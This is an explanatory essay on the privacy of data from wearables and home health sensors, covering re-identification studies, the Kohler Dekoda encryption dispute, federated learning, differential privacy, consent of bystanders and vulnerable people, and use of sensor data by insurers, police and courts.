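Sharing sensor data without names poses no privacy risk only if the recording itself does not identify the person. The 2018 paper *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* reports that makers of fitness trackers have maintained there is no such risk. Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense*, reviewed 72 studies of recognising people from wearable sensors. The methods typically identified the right person 86% to 100% of the time and needed between 1 and 300 seconds of recording. In one study, two seconds of brain waves were enough to identify the right person among 46 about 95% of the time.

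Of the 72 studies, 68 used groups of at most 73 people, and the largest group had 421. Chikwetu and colleagues searched for studies that demonstrated recognition, so they may have missed failed attempts.

Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, tried a much larger group, participants in a US health survey who wore a motion sensor on the wrist for a week. Software found the stretches of walking, and a separate model for each person learned to tell that person's walk from everyone else's. The share of people identified correctly at the first guess was:

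| People in the group | Walking data per person | Tested on the same days | Tested on a later day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 minutes | 78% | 28% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 97% | 59% |
| More than 10,000 | Best result with either amount | 65% | 5% |

The same-day figures overstate accuracy, because seconds from a single walk could end up in both the training and the test data. An attacker's results would usually be closer to the later-day figures. In those tests, the right person was still among the top 1% of guesses, about 108 people, up to 32% of the time. Anyone can download the survey's recordings, and someone who also knew the person's age, sex and height could shorten that list considerably.

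In *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026) warn that the WristPrint study re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw wrist-movement data. That figure does not show how well the method would work among a million watch owners, or a year later.

An attacker who wants to identify the person in an unnamed recording needs a second recording of that person with a name attached. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, call a match without a name "pseudo-reidentification" and report accuracy of up to 86% even with data from glucose monitors. They think outsiders are very unlikely to go from such a match to the person's name, but they do not dismiss the risk.

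The need for a second recording protects well against strangers, who rarely have one, but much less against organisations that do. Chikwetu and colleagues give the example of an employee with HIV who takes part in a stroke study. An employer that already held data from the employee's watch could look for the matching record in the study's unnamed data and read the diagnosis beside it. A watch company with millions of named accounts would be even better placed to do this.

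False matches limit the attack too. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) matched ECGs from 109 people with 85% accuracy. Their model wrongly matched 15.6% of the people it should have rejected as strangers, and rejected 12.8% of those it should have recognised. An attacker with these error rates who searched 1,000 unnamed ECGs for ten people would find about nine of them and wrongly match about 154 others, so about one match in 19 would be right. The experiment was also easier than a real attack, because the attacker's ECGs came from the same datasets as the targets.

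Nebeker and colleagues want researchers to share summaries instead of raw motion data where they can, and otherwise to restrict access and forbid recipients to re-identify anyone. Hallaj and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement called an enclave, where researchers analyse the data on a secure system and cannot take them out. A ban on re-identification is harder to enforce. The US National Institutes of Health can withdraw funding from researchers who break one, but this penalty does not deter people it does not fund.

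### Encryption and the Dekoda dispute

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. Most online services encrypt data on the way to their servers, which stops an eavesdropper on the network, and again in storage, which stops someone who steals a disk. In both cases the company has the keys. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the chosen recipient have them, so a messaging service cannot read the messages it passes on. A health tracker has no such recipient, but it can similarly encrypt records on the user's phone before backing them up, so that only the user's own devices can open them.

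When Kohler launched its Dekoda toilet camera in October 2025, it advertised the data as end-to-end encrypted. Simon Fondrie-Teitler, a technologist, thought this conflicted with the privacy policy. According to 404 Media's *Kohler's Smart Toilet Camera Not Actually End-to-End Encrypted*, he looked for a technical paper explaining the encryption and found none. He then examined the app's network traffic and saw no sign of an end-to-end encrypted connection. The best evidence came from Kohler's privacy team, which told him by email that data travels encrypted to the company's systems, "where it is decrypted and processed to provide our service".

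Kohler was therefore using ordinary web encryption, plus encryption in storage. In early December it told 404 Media that Dekoda is not a messaging app and that it had used "end-to-end encryption" to describe data passing between users and the company, which would make Kohler one of the two ends. flyingpenguin's blog post *Bottom Line on Kohler Toilet E2EE Claims* criticises Fondrie-Teitler for treating the term as having one fixed definition. But by Kohler's definition almost any shopping website is end-to-end encrypted, and a buyer who knew the term from WhatsApp or Signal would have concluded that Kohler could not see the pictures.

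The difference matters most if an attacker takes over the servers. Underhill (2025) points out in *Kohler’s Smart Toilet Camera Isn’t Actually End-to-End Encrypted* that the attacker could then get readable images, health results, times of use and device identifiers. Fondrie-Teitler did not find that anyone had misused the images. Kohler told him that it has technical and organisational controls to keep employees from seeing identifiable images, but customers cannot check these controls.

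Kohler also said that it trains its algorithms only on de-identified data. The app asks new users for permission to use their data for research and product development, and to de-identify that data. The privacy policy lets Kohler share de-identified data with other companies and train AI on it. A photograph of a toilet bowl is probably harder to match to a person than a heartbeat recorded by a watch, so removing names may protect Kohler's users better than it protects watch users, though nobody seems to have tested this.

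Kohler said in its December statement that it was evaluating feedback so that it could clear up any confusion. It does not seem to have announced any change to the encryption since, and Kohler Health (2026) was still promoting the device on its first anniversary in October. To make the original claim true in the usual sense, Kohler would have to analyse the images on the toilet or the phone, or use cryptography that computes on encrypted data, which is much slower than ordinary processing.

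Bonk (2026), in *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns*, reports that Ring, Amazon's camera company, still sends its data to the cloud, uses them there for smart-home features and then deletes them. Prompt deletion leaves little for a later thief to take, but customers have to trust Ring to do it.

### Processing on the device

A device that analyses its own recordings needs to send only the result. The wrist sensor in Koffman and colleagues' study took 80 readings a second in each of three directions, or about 20.7 million numbers a day. A watch that reduced these to one step count a minute would send 1,440 numbers a day. Those counts would not contain the walking fingerprint, which depends on how acceleration changes within fractions of a second.

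The summary would still contain private information. SensorFM inferred smoking and employment from one-minute summaries, and even a step count can show that someone works nights. Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026), in *NeuroPriv*, found a similar problem with brain waves. They reduced each stretch of recording from 36 people to 17 numbers, as a headset might before contacting a server. The numbers were meant to distinguish rest from mental arithmetic, and one model did so with a balanced accuracy of 79%. Another used them to identify the person with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 3% for guessing.

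On-device processing can also reduce accuracy, because a small processor can run only a small model. Developers often shrink a model by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, less precisely. Ten million weights take up 40 megabytes at 32 bits each and 10 megabytes at 8 bits. A weight of 0.7384 might become 0.74, and millions of such roundings can make the model slightly less accurate. The maker also doesn't receive the recordings it would otherwise use to find mistakes and improve the model.

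### Federated learning

Federated learning lets a maker improve a model without collecting those recordings. The server sends the current model to every device, each device adjusts it using its own data, and the server averages the adjusted versions. If three homes have n₁, n₂ and n₃ recordings and arrive at the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, then:

new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Suppose the homes have 100, 100 and 200 nights of breathing data and compute weights of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. Multiplying each weight by the number of nights gives 40, 50 and 140, so the new weight is 230 / 400, or 0.575. The server sends this weight back to the homes, and the process repeats.

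A contribution can still reveal health information to the server. If a high weight is typical of people with sleep apnoea, the third home's 0.70 is some evidence that someone there has it. Secure aggregation hides the individual values. The first and third homes share a secret number, say 5, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. The server then receives 45, 50 and 135, which still total 230. Real systems use large random numbers, so the masked values reveal almost nothing.

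Accuracy may suffer because homes differ. None of the three homes produced 0.575, and that value may not suit any of them well. Gomasta and colleagues also note that federated learning protects recordings during training but does not stop anyone from drawing inferences from the embeddings a device sends out when in use.

### What a trained model can reveal

A trained model can reveal whose recordings went into it, because models often do slightly better on data they were trained on. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who has a recording of someone can hide part of it, have the model fill the gap, and treat an unusually small error as a sign that the person was in the training data.

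Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested such attacks on four kinds of heart-signal model, each trained separately on each of five ECG datasets. They set the attacks to wrongly flag only 1% of people whose data the model had not used. When contrastive models were trained on either of the two datasets with only about 15 people, an attacker with access to the embeddings detected every participant tested. With the largest dataset, the same attack detected about 27%.

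Even when the embeddings were withheld, an attacker who saw only a single score for each stretch of recording detected up to 80% of participants in one of the small datasets.

These figures are uncertain because the team compared participants with an equal number of outsiders, and about 15 outsiders are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. The outsiders also came from other datasets, recorded with different equipment, so an attack may have detected differences between equipment or hospitals rather than between people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that revealing which hospital someone attended can also be harmful. A stricter test would train the model on half of a hospital's patients and use the other half as outsiders.

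The harm in revealing that someone's data was used to train a model depends on whose data the training set contains. Everyone in one of the small datasets had congestive heart failure, so learning that someone took part reveals a diagnosis. SensorFM was trained on data from five million people, and being one of them shows little more than that a person wore a Fitbit or Pixel Watch. Models trained on one clinic's patients therefore need more protection than models trained on millions of customers.

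### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one participant by adding random noise. For every possible result, it guarantees that:

probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without them

The same holds with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone took part, seeing the result can raise that estimate to at most 73% when ε is 1 and about 52% when ε is 0.1.

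Suppose the maker of a smart toilet wants to publish how many of its 100,000 users had blood in their stool last month, and the true number is 4,000. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the maker adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the published number would typically be off by about 10, which hardly matters. In a care home where three of 15 residents did, the same noise would make the number useless. Counts for small groups thus leak the most information and lose the most accuracy when protected.

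Developers can train a model in a similar way, by capping how far one person's data can change it at each step and then adding noise to the change. They can also use the method to generate artificial records that share the overall patterns of the real ones. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) argues that researchers can publish useful records of this kind from behavioural health studies. But the privacy loss adds up, so ten results each with an ε of 0.1 together guarantee only an ε of 1.

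Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset, but not the person a device is monitoring. A watch's alert has to depend on its wearer's pulse, and adding enough noise to hide the pulse would make the alert useless.

### Removing private traits from embeddings

Another approach is to remove private traits from the embedding and keep the useful signal. Gomasta and colleagues trained a network to do this with their 17 brain-wave numbers. One prediction head tried to tell rest from arithmetic, while three others tried to infer gender, age group and identity. Training adjusted the network so that the head for the task succeeded and the other three failed. The team then trained new attackers on the output, since a network that defeats one model may not defeat another. The best balanced accuracies were:

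| What the model infers | Original numbers | After removal | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or arithmetic | 78.8% | 78.1% | 50% |
| Gender | 85.8% | 56.3% | 50% |
| Age group | 78.9% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Identity | 69.2% | 20.6% | 2.8% |

Simpler defences were less effective. In a separate test, adding random noise lowered identification from 71.8% to 59.4%, and blanking the eight most revealing numbers lowered it to 51.8%, but both made age easier to infer.

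Even after removal, the attackers identified people about seven times as often as they would have by guessing. The network removed only the traits the team had chosen and labelled, so a classifier for depression might still work on its output. The task also suited the method, because telling rest from arithmetic has little to do with age. The risk of heart disease depends heavily on age, so removing every trace of age from a watch's embeddings would probably also remove some of the signal for the disease.

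### What a well-built device leaves open

Suppose a toilet camera analysed each picture itself, deleted it and kept only a daily result, which the user's phone encrypted before backing it up. The maker would then hold no readable pictures for employees to look at, thieves to steal or new prediction heads to analyse. That would address much of Brookman and Hans's concern about collection, unless the maker later sent out an update that uploaded the pictures, which few owners would notice.

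Encryption does not stop the owner from reading the data, because the owner has a key. Several family members can share one Dekoda, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Kohler Health unveils smart toilet device to capture data*. Their privacy from one another depends on how the maker designs the accounts. On any shared device, if the buyer's app shows everyone's results, it can reveal a partner's bleeding or a teenager's illness. A better design would give each adult a separate key and prevent the buyer from reading another adult's results without it. Even then, a controlling partner could demand to see the other person's phone.

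Guests have no account, and a sensor that records only when a user starts a session may protect them better than cryptography. Insight on Business' *Kohler Co. launches digital health venture* explains that Dekoda's users start each session with a fingerprint or the app. The camera should therefore not record a visitor who doesn't start one. Radar and Wi-Fi sensing have no such step, and encryption does not limit what the person running the router can do.

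## Whether consent covers the people sensed and the later uses

Protecting a recording from strangers doesn't establish that the person recorded agreed to it. A buyer who puts a sleep radar in a bedroom accepts terms that a partner, a child or an overnight guest may never see. The buyer also accepts future uses of the recordings, including some the maker has not yet thought of.

### People who live in or visit the home

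*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) divides bystanders into three groups: visitors; people who live in the home without controlling the device, such as tenants and relatives; and outsiders such as neighbours. A visitor who knows about a sensor can leave, but a tenant would have to move out to avoid it, and a teenager usually can't refuse. A neighbour behind a thin wall may be within range of a radar without entering the home, so nobody would think to ask for their consent.

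In Hermsen and colleagues' trial of a toilet seat, every resident signed a consent form, but guests did not. Ten of the 31 participants let other people use the seat, and one tried to persuade a neighbour and his son to use it. Eleven fitted it in an upstairs toilet so that visitors could use another one, partly to avoid questions. This protects guests well but requires a second toilet.

Parents can consent for their children, but a company may keep the data after the children grow up. If it keeps a baby's breathing data from 2026, that child will be an adult in 2044 without having made any decision about the data.

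Device makers mostly leave the buyer responsible for bystanders' consent. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examined the privacy policies of 20 doorbell and security camera brands. Eleven fully acknowledged that the device may record people other than its owner, and five did so in part. None gave bystanders a clear way to learn about the recording and object to it, and 12 gave them no way at all. EZVIZ's policy has customers "warrant" that other people have approved the use of their information. A similar term for a hidden radar would require its owner to ask every guest. Liu and colleagues found that policies rarely explain how an owner is supposed to obtain such approval.

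### People who work in the home

Consent means little when someone could lose their job for refusing. In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) compared interviews from Jordan in 2022 and 2025, before and after a data protection law. Most domestic workers there are migrants, who cannot resign, change employer or leave the country without the employer's written approval. "Nobody asked me," one worker said of a camera. In 2022 employers mainly justified monitoring as a safety measure. By 2025 some argued they were entitled to use cameras at home because the new law did not forbid it.

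Albayaydh and colleagues also say that workers moved from objecting to adapting. But they interviewed only eight workers in the first round and seven in the second, three of them new, so the shift could reflect who took part. Their evidence that workers could not realistically refuse is stronger because it rests on the conditions of employment.

Jordan's rules are unusually harsh, but the imbalance exists elsewhere. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, cites research showing that bystanders often worry more about video in other people's homes than in their own. In someone else's home, they are recorded without the benefits they get from a camera in their own.

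Sensors installed for an older person can also monitor the carers. Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, studied services that use motion, door and bed sensors to follow people's routines in three English council areas. Some relatives and council staff also used the data to check on paid carers. One relative complained to a care company after the sensors showed that carers spent little time in the kitchen, where the dishes were often dirty.

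Using sensor data to check on carers is a secondary use, and it can protect a vulnerable person from neglect. *Informing existing technology acceptance models* found that some professional carers thought cameras could prove their innocence, while some relatives wanted to use them to watch for misconduct. However, Wherton and colleagues report that some home-care staff were uneasy about how others would use the data. An employer could reduce that unease by telling carers in advance what the sensors record and who may check the recordings.

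### Residents with dementia

For *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 67 older people, relatives and professional carers in Switzerland. All three groups wanted to respect the older person's choice. If dementia had left that person legally unable to decide, they accepted a decision by the family or care team after someone had explained the technology to the person. One relative pointed out that people can put a robot away, but home sensors run all day. Participants saw pictures and a video instead of real devices, so their answers reflect principles more than experience.

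In practice, explanations are often incomplete. One relative in Wherton and colleagues' study told a woman with dementia that her sensors were "kind of alarms", because the full explanation would have confused and frustrated her. Another told a mother about the cameras in her home but doubted she understood that people could watch her through them. Some users refused the equipment, and the services removed it. Only three users gave interviews, mostly because others lacked the capacity to consent to one. Nearly everything the study reports about users' feelings therefore comes from relatives and staff.

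People who can't understand the terms of consent may still mind being watched. *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* quotes a man with dementia who, when asked about a camera that tracks people, said "I'd rather go somewhere else". Relatives can be uncomfortable too. *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* describes a son who had put a camera in his mother's room and disliked seeing her change her clothes.

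Checking on residents in person is also intrusive. *Distant Presence* (Iversen, Redmalm and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Swedish dementia care that sends data on residents' falls, location, activity and walking speed to staff phones without their doing anything or being aware of it. Staff said it let residents use the toilet in peace and spared them visits that made them anxious. A resident might well prefer a motion sensor to someone opening the door at 3 a.m. But this evidence comes from staff, whose interests may differ from residents'. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* attributes the faster spread of contactless sensors partly to a shortage of nurses.

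Even unanimous agreement can be hard to interpret. None of the residents in Glenn and colleagues' study declined the TrueLoo toilet seat, and about two thirds of survey respondents preferred that it alert caregivers directly. This suggests real support, but facility employees had approached the residents, who depended on them for daily care. The paper also does not explain how residents' capacity to consent was assessed.

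A more open dispute in English mental health wards concerns Oxevision, now renamed LIO, which uses an infrared sensor and camera in a patient's bedroom to measure pulse and breathing from a distance. Such technology has been widespread since at least 2018, according to a *Brief guide* by CQC, England's care regulator. In its *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings*, Stop Oxevision objects to 24-hour surveillance in every bedroom without continuing consent. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust (2025) defends the system, reporting that staff on two pilot wards thought it improved patients' sleep and physical health checks.

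NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (February 2025) cite a systematic review that found no good evidence that surveillance technology makes mental health wards safer, better or cheaper. Under the principles, hospitals should seek consent from every patient able to give it and never apply a technology to a whole ward by default. If a patient can't decide, someone with legal authority may decide for them. If nobody has that authority, staff must follow a formal process to determine the patient's best interests, and must ask the patient again if they regain the capacity to decide.

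Besides a signature, these rules require staff to show that the technology is the least restrictive way to meet the patient's needs. NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, objects that the rules do not oblige hospital trusts to comply. Some trusts have adopted similar rules themselves. For example, RDaSH's *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy* requires explicit consent before staff activate the system.

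### Abusive partners

Some people agree to monitoring because refusing would be dangerous. Refuge, a UK domestic abuse charity, has seen abusers use health rings and watches to monitor step counts, track location and exploit fertility data. In Forensic Focus' *Emma Pickering, Head Of Technology-Facilitated Abuse And Economic Empowerment, Refuge*, Pickering explains that abusers infer a woman's movements from her step count or follow her through linked cloud accounts. A few thousand extra steps are enough to suggest that she left the house, so abusers don't need a medical model to infer this.

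Nobody has a good estimate of how common such abuse is. Pickering's team had 967 referrals in the year to March 2026, up from 542 the year before, according to *Refuge data reveals 78% rise in tech and economic abuse referrals* in Today's Family Lawyer. But the total also includes economic abuse and does not show how many cases involved body sensors.

*Abuse Vectors* identifies 32 smart devices that abusers have used, and sorts the abuse into covert spying, unauthorised access, repurposing and intended use. Intended use is especially hard to prevent because the product is working as designed. For example, an app that shares a couple's sleep data shows each partner when the other was awake. In *Spy-oT*, people with varying technical skills explored how to misuse home devices, and all concentrated on non-technical methods. The researchers concluded that access controls and activity logs need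 redesigning.

A better consent form would do little to stop an abuser, who can insist that a partner accept it or use the partner's phone to accept it. A way to stop sharing data without alerting the abuser would help more. An activity log can show a victim who has viewed her data, but if her partner can also read the log, he may learn that she has checked.

### What a buyer cannot foresee

Even an adult who lives alone and reads all the terms can't know what a company will infer. Terms usually list purposes, such as research or improving the product. They can't list every inference, because a company can later train a new prediction head on other people's answers, as Google did for smoking. The company can then run it on the stored data of customers who would have refused to answer.

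The terms can also change after someone buys a device. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew an option that had let some US Echo speaker owners keep recordings of their requests from going to its servers. Those owners had to accept the change or stop using the voice assistant.

Few people read terms of service. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment and allowed the network to share their data with employers. Almost all of the students (98%) missed these clauses. Shorter terms might have helped them, but would not have disclosed an inference that nobody had planned.

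### One broad consent or many narrow ones

Researchers who want to reuse data often ask for broad consent, a single agreement to many future studies, usually with a committee to review each one. They can instead ask again for each new use, for instance through an app. Most of the evidence on how people respond comes from genetic and medical research.

In 2017 Saskia Sanderson and colleagues surveyed 13,000 US patients about joining a research collection of samples and health records. They randomly varied whether patients would give broad consent or choose among types of research, and how widely their data would be shared. About 66% were willing to join, with no difference between the versions. But the question was hypothetical, and only 16% of those invited responded.

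In a 2010 paper, Evette Ludman and colleagues described asking 1,340 participants in an existing study whether their data could go into a federal research database, and 86% agreed. Among 365 of those who agreed and then answered a survey, 90% said it was important that the researchers had asked, and two thirds would have found it unacceptable to be told without being asked. People may therefore be happy with a new use of their data and still object to someone else deciding it for them.

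Asking for consent to each study can reduce participation. If 86% agreed to each of ten studies and their decisions were independent, only 22% would agree to all ten (0.86¹⁰). The real figure would be higher, since the same people tend to agree each time, but people who ignore messages would drop out and might differ in health from those who reply. Frequent requests can also become a formality. Agreement rates also depend partly on the design of the form. In a 2020 experiment on cookie notices, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

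People also care who receives the data. In Hermsen and colleagues' trial, 22 participants were willing to share their toilet data. Of these, 18 would share them with medical professionals, seven with scientists and only two with the manufacturer. A single "I agree" does not record these differences, and with most consumer devices the manufacturer receives the data first.

### Where the data go

Some later uses are routine, while others are so far only fears.

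| Later use of sensor data | Status |
|---|---|
| Advertising based on requests to a smart speaker | Documented |
| Advertising based on illness inferred from a watch | Feared |
| Insurance rewards for recorded exercise | Documented and set out in the terms |
| Higher premiums for illness inferred from a watch | Feared |
| Infection alerts for military personnel | Documented |
| Palantir's access to ordinary Oura users' data | Feared, and Oura denies it |
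| Training AI models | Documented, and some makers' terms permit it |
| Analysis by a chat assistant | Documented, when the user connects the data |
| Sale in a bankruptcy | Documented for DNA data, and many makers' terms permit it |

**Advertisers and brokers.** Umar Iqbal and colleagues simulated users who made requests to Echo speakers on different subjects, then measured what advertisers bid to reach each one. Some bids were up to 30 times higher than for a user who made no such requests. The advertising reflected what the users asked for, not how their voices sounded. US regulators have also taken action against health apps for sharing sensitive data with advertising companies, but in the best-known cases users had typed the information in. In a 2023 Duke University study, 11 data brokers were willing to sell information about people's mental health. So a market for health inferences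 exists, but this evidence does not show that the inferences come from watch data.

John Hancock, a US life insurer, offers discounts and rewards to customers who share exercise data from a wearable. These customers know about this use and gain from it, so their consent is clearer than for most other uses. But such discounts can raise the price for people who keep their data private. Suppose an insurer needs an average of $1,000 per customer and gives half of them $100 off. Unless the scheme reduces claims, the full price has to rise to $1,050, so customers who don't share pay $50 more than before. Someone whose disability limits exercise may pay more even after agreeing to share.

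In 2018 West Virginia's insurance agency for public employees planned to charge members more if they did not take part in a wellness programme that used a fitness app. The agency backed down during a dispute that led to a teachers' strike. The teachers could resist because they acted together, which a single employee offered a "voluntary" tracker can't do.

Conroy and colleagues reported in 2022 that 9,381 US Defense Department personnel wore Oura rings and Garmin watches to test a model that detects infection. The model flagged COVID-19 an average of 2.3 days before a test, with an AUC of 0.82. Early warning can protect a whole unit, but a soldier may find it hard to refuse a request that a commander supports.

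In August 2025 Oura announced that it would make rings in Texas for the Defense Department, its largest business customer. Many users then feared that their data would reach the government through Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts. Oura's chief executive, Tom Hale, replied that Oura does not sell users' data and that neither Palantir nor the department could see ordinary customers' data. He described the link with Palantir as a small software arrangement for the military programme, inherited from a firm Oura had bought. No evidence has emerged that Palantir received consumer data, but customers cannot check whether the military and consumer systems are separate, so they have to rely on Oura's account.

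Google used customers' watch data to train the AI model SensorFM, and Kohler's policy permits AI training on de-identified toilet data. Withdrawing consent after training has limited effect. A company can delete someone's recordings, but removing their influence from a finished model generally requires retraining it or using methods that are hard to verify.

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records and data from services such as Apple Health. OpenAI said it would not use these conversations to train its main models. Users choose to share this data, but the assistant can combine a resting pulse with whatever they have typed about drinking, work or a divorce. Its conclusions may also be wrong. When the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler connected ten years of Apple Watch data, ChatGPT gave his heart health an F, and his doctor disagreed.

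The DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy had warned that the data could pass to a new owner. More than two dozen states went to court to block any sale made without customers' express consent. In the end, a non-profit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, paid $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy policy. By June, about 1.9 million customers had asked for deletion. The others may have been content with the sale, or may never have read the company's emails. A sensor company's recordings could be sold in the same way, and the buyer might want them for a different business.

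### The case for reuse

Unplanned uses can have great public value. Between 2013 and 2016, about 100,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a long-term health study, wore a wrist motion sensor for a week. They had agreed to open-ended health research. In 2023 Ann-Kathrin Schalkamp and colleagues used the recordings to show that people who later developed Parkinson's disease moved less as early as seven years before diagnosis. A consent form limited to the questions researchers had in 2013 might have prevented that study.

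Many people also willingly trade their data for benefits. A 2018 RAND Europe study covered over 400,000 members of Vitality, the insurance scheme John Hancock uses. Members who took a discounted Apple Watch, with payments that rose in months when they exercised less, were about 34% more active than those without the offer. Vitality commissioned the study, and people who accept such an offer may already be keen to exercise. Still, it would be patronising to assume that people who accept don't understand the bargain.

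Broad consent can also lose trust, as UK Biobank's experience shows. In 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had given insurance-sector companies access to volunteers' data, although early public statements had said insurers would not get it. UK Biobank replied that the data carried no names, that the projects were health research, and that the earlier assurance concerned information about identifiable people. Some volunteers may have thought they had ruled out helping insurers at all, even though their own policies were not at stake.

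### Better forms or fixed limits

Better consent forms can solve part of the problem. A competent adult who can refuse without penalty should be able to give a watch's data to medical researchers, and a form that names the recipients and reports new studies would make that choice more meaningful. But forms can't protect a guest who doesn't know about a radar, a resident who forgets it is there, a soldier under orders or a woman afraid of her partner. These people need protections that don't depend on their consent, such as sensors that stay off until someone starts them, or rules on what an employer may receive.

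Fixed limits can also block useful research. A ban on inferring any disease that the original terms did not name would have stopped the Parkinson's research as well as the insurer's risk score. Limits on who may receive an inference, and what they may decide with it, would do less harm. They would let researchers look for early signs of Parkinson's but prevent an insurer from using the result to set someone's premium.

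The European Commission combined the two approaches when it approved Google's purchase of Fitbit in 2020. Google had to promise not to use European users' Fitbit health data for its advertising, even if they consented. Users could decide whether other Google services, such as Search and Maps, could use the data. The promises last ten years, and the Commission may extend the one on advertising by up to ten more.

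## When police and courts may use the data

A court can order Google to hand over Fitbit data, despite the company's promises to limit its own use of the data. Police and prosecutors have already used data from watches, pacemakers and household devices. Most of it showed when someone moved, and very little depended on a model's inference about health.

### Cases so far

Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had shot his wife, Connie, in their Connecticut home on 23 December 2015. Her Fitbit showed her moving around for about an hour after the time he gave for the shooting, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Court upholds conviction in Fitbit murder case despite missteps by prosecutor* (2025). The Connecticut Supreme Court's *State v. Dabate* (2025) puts the shooting at 10:05 a.m., when the device stopped counting steps. A jury convicted him of murder, the trial judge sentenced him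 to 65 years, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in March 2025. The strong case against him also included the home security system's log, Connie's Facebook activity and his DNA on the gun.

Dabate's appeal challenged the reliability of the Fitbit data but did not object to their collection on privacy grounds. The device was his wife's, and under US constitutional law people can generally object only to searches that intrude on their own privacy.

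When Ross Compton's house in Ohio burned down in 2016, he told police that he had packed several bags, broken a window and thrown the bags out before escaping. Police got a warrant for his pacemaker data. A cardiologist who reviewed his heart rate and rhythm thought it highly improbable that a man in his condition had done all that so quickly. Prosecutors charged Compton with arson and insurance fraud, and in 2017 a judge refused to exclude the data. Compton died in 2020, before a jury could consider the cardiologist's inference at trial.

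Arkansas prosecutors charged James Bates with murder after Victor Collins died in Bates's hot tub in 2015. Police wanted recordings from Bates's Amazon Echo speaker. Amazon resisted, arguing that free-speech rights protect what people ask a speaker, and handed the recordings over only after Bates agreed. A smart water meter had logged about 140 gallons between 1 and 3 a.m., which police took as a sign that Bates had hosed down the patio. The defence argued that the meter's clock was wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2017, saying that the evidence supported more than one reasonable explanation.

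Sensor data can also help a suspect. After Nicole VanderHeyden's murder in Wisconsin in 2016, police first suspected her boyfriend, Doug Detrie. His Fitbit had counted only 12 steps during the hours when she died, and a jury later convicted another man, George Burch.

Two recent cases involved data from the body. At Karen Read's 2025 murder retrial in Massachusetts, lawyers disagreed about why the victim's phone had logged him climbing stairs. The defence argued that he had gone into a house, while prosecutors said the phone was still in a moving car. The jury acquitted Read of murder, though it had many other reasons for doubt. In February 2026, Arizona investigators used the time when Nancy Guthrie's pacemaker lost contact with her phone to help establish when the 84-year-old disappeared from her home.

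### Searches of homes, records and urine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant that specifies what they may search. A judge must first find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. These requirements apply only to searches, so most of the important rulings are about what counts as a search.

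In *Kyllo* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court called this a search, even though the camera showed only warm patches on the outside of the building. Its rule covers the use of technology to learn details of a home's interior that police could otherwise have learned only by going in, at least if the public does not generally use that technology. Officers who parked outside and captured Wi-Fi beamforming feedback to find out who was in the kitchen would seem to fall under this rule. A prosecutor could reply that almost everyone owns a Wi-Fi receiver, although few people use one to identify their neighbours.

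Police rarely need to collect the data themselves, because companies already hold much of it. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979, reasoning that customers took the risk that the company would pass the information on. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to seven days of records showing which masts a man's mobile phone had connected to, because such records reveal far more than a list of calls and people can hardly avoid creating them.

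Two months later, a federal appeals court considered household data from Naperville, an Illinois city that runs its own electricity supply. The city had installed meters that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes, which can show when people are at home and which appliances they run. The court held that collecting the data was a search, and that residents had not chosen to share the data because the city offered no other meter. But it found the search reasonable because the city was managing a power grid, not looking for crime. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or police could get them easily.

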